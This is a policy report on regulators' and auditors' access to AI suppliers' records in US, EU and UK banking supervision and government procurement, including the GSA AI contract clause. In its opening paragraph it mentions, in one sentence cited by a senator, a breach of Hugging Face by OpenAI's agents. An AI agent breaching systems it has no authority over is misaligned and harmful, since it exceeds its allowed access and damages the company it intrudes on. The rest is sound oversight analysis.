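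On 23 October, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the regulators to scrap the new policies, as Hill (2026) reports in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* quotes her argument that an "abnormal" cyber risk "may not be easily quantifiable", particularly while AI is changing what attackers can do. She feared that examiners would have to leave weaknesses alone until harm was likely, and cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In a February letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators had similarly argued that the proposal would stop regulators from acting before problems grew.

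Warren's objection is strongest for rare but severe failures. If a flaw has a 5% chance of letting an attacker empty a bank's payment accounts this year, few people would call the loss likely, but a prudent bank would fix the flaw at once. Still, she overstates the case when she suggests that the OCC and FDIC can act only when harm is likely, because an MRA requires a reasonable expectation of harm, which is a lower standard. The agencies also list unsupported operating systems and poor patching as examples of weaknesses that other controls may not offset. Whether an AI agent's excessive permissions count as such a weakness will depend on how examiners apply the rule, which took effect only on 2 November.

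The FDIC has since opened a 45-day comment period on its own technology examinations. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency wants to know how examiners can tell poorly managed technology from properly controlled experiments, and whether the rating system is fair. The agency also asks how examiners should assess banks' patching, their response to ransomware and AI threats, and their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The request could lead to a better test of AI agents, but it changes nothing yet. The FDIC also says it does not want to "deter" banks from new technology, which is consistent with the August rule.

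### How the European Union reaches suppliers

EU law relies more on contracts than on a broad reading of an old statute. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, specifies what banks and other financial firms must include in their agreements with technology suppliers. Every agreement must require the supplier to cooperate with the bank's supervisors and to help when an incident affects the service.

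If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", including the right to copy relevant documents on site if they are critical to the supplier's operations. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service. Customer payments would normally be an important function, but paying the bank's own cleaning contractor might not be, so the invoice agent could fall under the weaker terms.

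For important functions, a 2025 regulation on subcontracting extends the access and audit rights along the chain of subcontractors. A model developer that provides part of a cloud company's service would have to accept these rights if it counts as a subcontractor. If it only licensed a copy of the model to the cloud company, it could argue, much as it could in the United States, that it supplied a product, not a service.

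DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was primarily a developer of AI models. The supervisors update the list every year. A lead overseer can demand documents from a designated supplier, investigate it and inspect its premises. If the supplier refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or up to about €180 million over six months.

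The overseer's recommendations on how to fix a problem are not binding in the same way. A supplier may explain why it will not follow one. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or end their use of the service. The overseer can carry out an inspection outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities do not object.

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and adds duties for them. These systems must automatically log events while they run, and the supplier and the bank must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. In most cases, a bank's financial supervisor will enforce these rules against it. The supervisor will be able to see the supplier's technical documents and training data, and its source code if other ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. The duties were due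 to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The AI Act's high-risk category does not cover payments, and it expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore have to keep logs under the Act for the model that refuses a £5,000 loan but not for the agent that sends £48,000 to a thief. Other parts of the Act apply to developers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from these developers and fine them. But it uses those powers to enforce the Act, not to help a bank examiner trace a payment.

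### How the United Kingdom reaches suppliers

Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA and the PRA require a bank to hand over information and documents they reasonably need. For important outsourced work, their rules also require the bank to ensure they can access the supplier's relevant data and premises. As in the EU, the bank has to obtain that access in its contract with the supplier.

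If the regulator needs technical help, section 166 allows it to commission a report from an outside expert, whom the Act calls a skilled person, or to require the bank to commission one. The bank normally pays. Anyone who provides services to the bank in relation to the matter must give the expert all the help the expert reasonably requires, and a court can enforce that duty. The duty could apply to a model developer if what it does for the bank counts as providing a service.

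A formal investigation reaches further, because the investigator can require any person to produce relevant documents, whether or not they have a contract with the bank. This requirement may still be difficult to enforce against a foreign company that keeps its records abroad.

The critical third parties regime gives regulators direct powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The regulators can demand information, commission expert reviews and give the supplier directions. They cannot fine it, but they can criticise it publicly or limit the services it provides to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025 and bind only companies that HM Treasury designates. It had designated none by January 2026, when the Treasury Committee urged it to act on AI and cloud providers. The list may have changed since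 then, so it is worth checking before relying on these powers.

### One request in three systems

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay its customers' bills. The agent makes 50,000 payments a day and normally sends about 3 in every 100,000 to the wrong account. On 9 March the rate jumps to 90 in 100,000, and over four days the agent misdirects 180 payments instead of the expected six. According to the bank's log, a new release of the model began running on the morning of the 9th. But the bank also edited the agent's instructions that day, so the timing does not establish what caused the errors.

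The examiner asks for the developer's record of what changed in the model, when the new release reached this bank and what tests it had passed. The bank bought the model through a cloud company and has only a two-line notice of the change.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the bank | Everything it holds, under the examination statutes | Everything relevant, under banking law and DORA | Everything reasonably required, under section 165 |
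| From the cloud company | Records of its work for the bank, under the Bank Service Company Act | Records covered by the audit terms; more if it is a designated supplier | Records covered by the contract; help for a skilled person; more if it is designated |
| From the developer | Disputed under the Act; possibly by subpoena | The same audit terms, if it is a subcontractor for the payment service | Help for a skilled person, if it serves the bank; documents in a formal investigation |
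| Main obstacle | Whether the developer performs a service for the bank | Whether the developer is a subcontractor or only licensed a product | Whether the regulator will open an investigation, and where the records are |

In all three systems, the examiner may be able to answer part of the question from the cloud company's record, which should show exactly when the new release started handling the bank's requests. If the errors began two hours before that, the examiner can look at the bank's edited instructions instead. Only the developer is likely to know what changed inside the model.

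In the United States, the regulator can seek that record even if it loses the argument about the Bank Service Company Act, because federal law also lets it issue subpoenas in connection with examinations and investigations and ask a court to enforce them. The developer could object that its internal tests have too little to do with the bank's affairs. A subpoena is also slower and more confrontational than a routine request, and an examiner may hesitate to seek one over 180 payments. In practice, the examiner may press the bank to get the record from its supplier, which will work only if the bank's contract lets it demand the record.

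Handing the record to a regulator does not make it public. US freedom of information law exempts bank examination material and trade secrets, and a bank generally may not reveal what its examiners concluded. EU supervisors have a duty of professional secrecy. In the UK, it is a crime to disclose confidential information the regulator has received unless the people concerned consent or a legal exception applies, such as sharing it with another authority.

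A developer might still worry about the regulator's security. In late November, an intruder gained access to systems at the US Treasury's financial crime unit, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The OCC's *Examinations* (2026) describes a joint statement in which US bank regulators say they will consider ways to reduce the amount of highly sensitive information they collect and store. They also promise to tell affected banks within 72 hours about a material breach of confidential supervisory information. Because that promise is to banks, a developer would want its customer to pass the warning on. The developer could also offer to let the examiner read the record on the developer's premises, as Amazon reportedly did.

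The customers whose payments went astray would not normally get the developer's record from the examiner in any of the three systems, but they could ask a court to order the bank or the developer to disclose its own copy. That copy does not generally become secret just because a regulator has read it.

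## What auditors of government AI contracts may see

An auditor of a US agency's use of AI has powers inside the agency much like a bank examiner's inside a bank, but what the auditor can see at the supplier depends largely on how the agency bought the product. Most audit rights in federal contracts long predate AI and are mainly meant for finding out whether a contractor has overcharged, so they are less useful for finding out why a model gave a wrong answer.

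### The ordinary audit rights

When a US agency negotiates a contract worth more than $350,000, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) normally requires an audit and records clause. If the contractor bills for its costs or hours, or had to certify its cost data, the contracting officer may examine the records behind those figures. The clause also gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) access to the contractor's "directly pertinent" records and lets it interview employees about them. These rights generally last until three years after final payment. The contractor does not have to create records for GAO that it would not otherwise keep.

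The Supreme Court read similar words narrowly in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983). GAO wanted to see a drug company's records under fixed-price contracts. The court let GAO examine records of the direct costs of making the drugs but not, in general, of the company's spending on research, marketing or administration. An AI developer could argue by analogy that training and testing its model count as research, and that only the service it provided to the agency is directly pertinent to the contract.

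Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can see all of their agency's records and can subpoena documents from outside it, even from a company that has no contract with the agency. A court can enforce the subpoena if the documents are reasonably relevant to the inspector general's work. But most of them cannot force a private company's staff to testify, so they may obtain a developer's log without anyone to explain it.

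### Why commercial products come with weaker rights

Since 1994, federal law has required agencies to prefer commercial products, meaning products of a kind also sold outside government. General-purpose AI models clearly qualify. The FAR normally leaves the audit and records clause out of commercial contracts, on the theory that competition and market prices already protect the taxpayer. GAO still has a narrower right to see the main contractor's records on larger commercial contracts, but that right usually doesn't extend to the contractor's own commercial suppliers. GAO may therefore be unable to see the developer's records when an agency buys a model through a reseller.

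No official figure shows what share of federal AI spending goes to commercial products, but it is probably most. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that 43 agencies had signed up within a few months for commercial AI deals arranged by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the rest of the government can use. These deals offered an agency-wide licence for $1 or less. An auditor has no reason to check whether a $1 licence was overpriced. The agency's staff might still use the model in thousands of decisions, and the market price doesn't show whether those decisions were sound.

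### The penalty for false statements

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government payment or makes a false statement material to one. Recklessly disregarding the truth counts as knowing, but an honest mistake does not. The company owes three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim.

Suppose a contractor charges an agency $50,000 a month for an AI tool, of which $10,000 is for a working audit trail. The contractor learns that the trail has stopped recording, tells nobody and sends 12 more invoices. The government's loss is $120,000, which the False Claims Act triples to $360,000. Penalties on the 12 invoices add between $168,000 and $348,000, so the contractor could owe up to $708,000.

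The Act also helps investigators get evidence. The Department of Justice can demand documents, written answers and testimony before it files a case. An employee who knows about the broken audit trail can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of any money recovered.

Under the False Claims Act, a false statement must be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that paying a contractor in full despite knowing it has broken a requirement is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that notices an empty audit trail and keeps paying may ruin a later case. The Act also does nothing about a supplier that admits it keeps few records.

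### What the White House told agencies to negotiate

The ordinary rights are weak for commercial AI, so an agency has to ask for better ones in the contract. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for AI contracts in memorandum M-25-22, issued on 3 April 2025 alongside its memorandum on using AI. M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued since about the start of October 2025 and to older contracts that an agency renews after that. Agencies must settle who owns the data, bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and guard against becoming dependent on one supplier. For high-impact uses, the contract must let the agency meet OMB's requirements for testing and monitoring.

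The memorandum does not cover national security systems or AI built into common commercial products, such as word processors. It appears to remain in force. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) cited it as federal policy on 28 October 2026, but an auditor should confirm its status with OMB before relying on it.

A second OMB memorandum, from December 2025, requires agencies to obtain enough information from suppliers to judge whether their language models are truthful and politically neutral. Federal News Network reports that the memorandum also tells agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. OMB acknowledged that a reseller may have little information to give unless the developer cooperates.

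### From the March draft to the September clause

GSA turned these policies into a standard contract term, clause 552.239-7001. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final version on 28 September, effective 19 October.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let auditors see the most. It would have required any AI system that worked through intermediate steps to summarise its actions and decision points, record why it sent a request to one model instead of another, and supply links and relevant excerpts for every source it used. Contractors would have had to provide tools with which the government could keep detailed records of all processing of its data. They would also have had to disclose every AI system they used in performing the contract within 30 days of the award.

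Much of the industry's opposition concerned other parts of the draft, which banned AI components made or controlled by non-US companies and did not let a system refuse a government request because of the supplier's own policies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to the government, warned that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the federal market. The coalition had a commercial interest in saying so, but its warning matters for auditing because an agency cannot audit a supplier that declines to bid.

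The June draft dropped the ban on foreign components, and it protected trade secrets, source code and model weights from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also divided suppliers into four roles, each with its own duties. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several of the changes but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that a federal contractor is using it. Nvidia argued that duties should depend on the data, regardless of where the model came from, and the final clause largely adopted that approach.

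| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Suppliers behind the contractor | The contractor answers for all of them | Duties depend on four defined roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
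| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing a failed system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Reasonable costs, with a cap | No more than 25% of the affected order |

GSA did not accept all of the contractors' objections. It kept its ownership of government data, the ban on training with that data, and its right to test the model, and it widened its power to suspend use. Mondaq (2026) notes that the clause still overrides the contractor's commercial terms, one of the industry's main complaints. This helps auditors because a supplier cannot rely on a click-through agreement that forbids customers to test its model.

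People mostly reacted to the final version with relief. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who called it a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw terms that could keep technology companies out of the market. Much of the praise was for removing detailed rules on political neutrality, which have little bearing on whether an auditor can reconstruct a decision.

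### What the final clause requires

The most important sentence for an auditor requires the model to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", as MeriTalk quotes it. A system that retrieves documents, calls other tools or reasons in stages must provide a summary of the steps it records. The agency must be able to see this summary in the product's user interface, if there is one, and to retrieve the summary and an audit trail through an API (a connection for other software). An agency could therefore copy the trail to its own storage every night.

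The parties may disagree about what is "commercially reasonable." A supplier might argue that keeping every retrieved passage for three years would cost more than the product earns. An agency that needs those passages should specify them in the order.

The contractor must also report certain events. Legal 500 lists most of the deadlines, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports the seven-day rule.

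| Event | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| A planned material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days beforehand |
| The developer announces that it will retire the model | Within 5 business days of the developer's notice |
| A change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse | Within 7 days |
| A material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actually knowing about it |
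| A security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, with daily updates until the contractor resolves it |

The contractor's 72 hours to report a violation start when it learns of the violation. If the developer of the underlying model discovers a problem on 2 March and tells the contractor on the 20th, the contractor has until the 23rd to report it. Contractors can shorten the developer's delay only by requiring prompt notice in their supply agreements, and they may lack the bargaining power to get it.

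GSA's AI contract clause passes its duties to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, as long as they handle government data. This would normally cover a developer that runs the model for the agency, but probably not one that sold a copy to a cloud company and never receives the agency's data, although that developer may be the only company that knows how the model changed. The main contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and can use their signed attestations to demonstrate compliance, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a legal alert from Wiley. A knowingly false attestation could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, but a contractor that reasonably believed the attestation was true would have a good defence.

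The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director told Will she did not know exactly what the phrase about ideology meant. An auditor investigating a wrong answer can rely on the broader right to test for any factor, without having to interpret that phrase.

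If the government ends the contract because the contractor failed to comply, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, an agency that spends $160,000 on removal can recover at most $100,000. On a $1 order, the limit is 25 cents. Agencies with the cheapest licences would therefore bear almost all of the removal cost, and may be slow to suspend a model that their staff depend on.

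### What the clause leaves out

An auditor should first check whether the contract contains the clause. The clause is a class deviation, a change that GSA makes to its own purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. It applies to GSA's procurements, so an agency that buys AI under its own contract has to write its own terms. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts in an update scheduled for 6 November. For other existing contracts, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets the contracting officer decide whether to add it, and the government may have to give the contractor something in return.

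The clause also generally does not cover AI that a contractor uses internally. Suppose an agency hires a consultancy to assess 80 bids, and the consultancy runs them through its own language model before writing its report. The agency is buying advice, not a model, and its staff never use the system. Unless the contracting officer has specified otherwise, the clause gives the agency no audit trail and no notice when the model changes. The March draft would at least have required the consultancy to disclose the model. The contract's other rules on confidential information still apply, but an auditor could use them only to check whether the consultancy was allowed to put the bids into the model, not to find out how the model handled them.

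Auditors may also lack access to logs and metadata. The March draft counted these as Data Outputs, which the government would own, but the final clause excludes them, according to Mondaq. The contractor must let the agency export its government data in a standard format, but the export might not include logs that don't meet the definition of government data. The agency would still have the audit trail, which contains only a summary. If the summary reads "searched the bid and found no certificate", an auditor would need the full log to see which 40 pages the system opened.

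The final clause may also protect some logs as "government usage context", which it defines as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. Lawfare had criticised the proposed clause for using that phrase without defining it. The definition helps establish what a supplier may not exploit, but requiring a supplier to keep a log confidential does not by itself require it to give an auditor a copy.

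Timing may be the main practical difficulty. The contractor must preserve evidence for 90 days after a security incident, but a wrong answer is not usually one. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. The government has at least six years after a violation to bring a False Claims Act case. An agency that wants to keep evidence that long should copy it before the contract ends or order the contractor to keep it.

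### What an auditor could establish about one answer

Suppose an agency uses an AI tool, bought under the clause, to check bids for a cleaning contract. On 3 November the tool reports that one bid has no insurance certificate, although the certificate is on page 212. The contracting officer rejects the bid, and an inspector general's auditor asks about the rejection the following April.

| Question | Could the auditor answer it? |
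|---|---|
| Was the tool's report wrong? | Yes, by opening the bid at page 212 |
| What did the agency put in, and what came out? | Yes, if the agency kept or exported its data |
| Which steps did the tool take? | In part, from the summary of the steps it recorded |
| Did it read page 212? | Only if the tool recorded the pages it read and someone kept that record |
| Which model was running? | Probably, from the contract and change notices, although a minor update may have needed no notice |
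| Why did the model miss the certificate? | Not from the clause, which does not require an account of the model's reasoning |
| Did an official check before rejecting the bid? | Perhaps, from the agency's own file |

The auditor can establish the most important facts without the supplier's help. The tool was wrong, the certificate was in the bid, and the contracting officer had the authority to reject the bid and a duty to decide correctly. If nothing in the file shows that anyone looked for the certificate, the agency has to answer for that, whatever happened inside the model.

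It is harder to divide the blame between the agency and the supplier, because two different failures could produce the same summary. The tool might have read only the first 200 pages, much as the script that reviewed veterans' contracts cut long documents short, or it might have read page 212 and misinterpreted it.

A test might show why the tool missed the certificate. The auditor could ask the agency to copy the bid, move the certificate to page 10 in the copy, and run each version 20 times. If the tool always finds the certificate on page 10 and never on page 212, a limit on length is the likely cause, and the supplier should have disclosed it. If the tool misses it about equally often in both places, the auditor should look at the certificate itself, which may be a poor scan. The government's right to test allows this while the contract lasts. But if the supplier replaced the model in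 January, the test would run on the new model and give little evidence of what happened in November.

To go further, the inspector general could subpoena the full log from the supplier, and from the developer if necessary, but this would work only if they still had it. An agency could avoid most of this trouble by adding a term to the order that requires the supplier to keep full logs for three years after final payment and to release them to GAO and the inspector general. The supplier will probably charge for the storage, but the cost seems worth paying for decisions that reject a bidder.

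### How the United Kingdom audits public contracts

The National Audit Office (NAO) audits UK central government and reports to Parliament. Under the National Audit Act 1983, its head may examine whether departments use their resources economically, efficiently and effectively. He can see any document the department holds or controls that he reasonably requires for that purpose. The NAO has a good argument that a department controls a supplier's logs if the contract entitles the department to them, but a much weaker one if the contract doesn't mention them. Separate legislation gives the NAO access to some contractors' documents when it audits accounts, and the government's standard contracts often add audit terms. As in the United States, the contract largely determines how much an auditor can learn about the model.

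The NAO cannot fine anyone or overturn an award. It relies on publicity and on the Public Accounts Committee.

Section 98 of the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires a public buyer to keep records that it considers sufficient to explain each material decision in awarding a contract. The buyer must also keep its communications with suppliers from before the contract begins, and must hold all these records for three years after entering into the contract. The duty applies however the buyer made its decisions, including with its own AI or a consultancy's.

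But the buyer judges what is sufficient. In the cleaning example, a British council might keep a clear and complete but wrong note that the bid "lacked an insurance certificate", and regard the decision as explained. A prudent buyer would also keep the tool's output, its version number and the name of the official who checked the output. Three years may also be too short a time to keep records, since a cleaning contract can run for five and an auditor may need to review the award because of a dispute in the fourth.

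### What public audits have found so far

Published audits have mainly examined how agencies manage AI, and much less what suppliers' records can prove. In January 2026, GAO reported that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and GSA were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. If one agency discovers it cannot get a supplier's logs, the next may therefore sign the same terms without being warned. The inspector general's review of chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs, described earlier, did not depend on a supplier's refusal to provide evidence.

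The UK Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government's public register of algorithmic tools had only 33 records that January, although departments were already supposed to be using it. Auditors cannot ask for a tool's logs if they do not know that a department has the tool.

No published audit appears to have tested the GSA clause, which is less than two months old. An early audit could take a small sample of orders, pick one answer from each and ask the agency to produce the audit trail within a week. This would also test whether the API for downloading trails works at agencies that have never used it.
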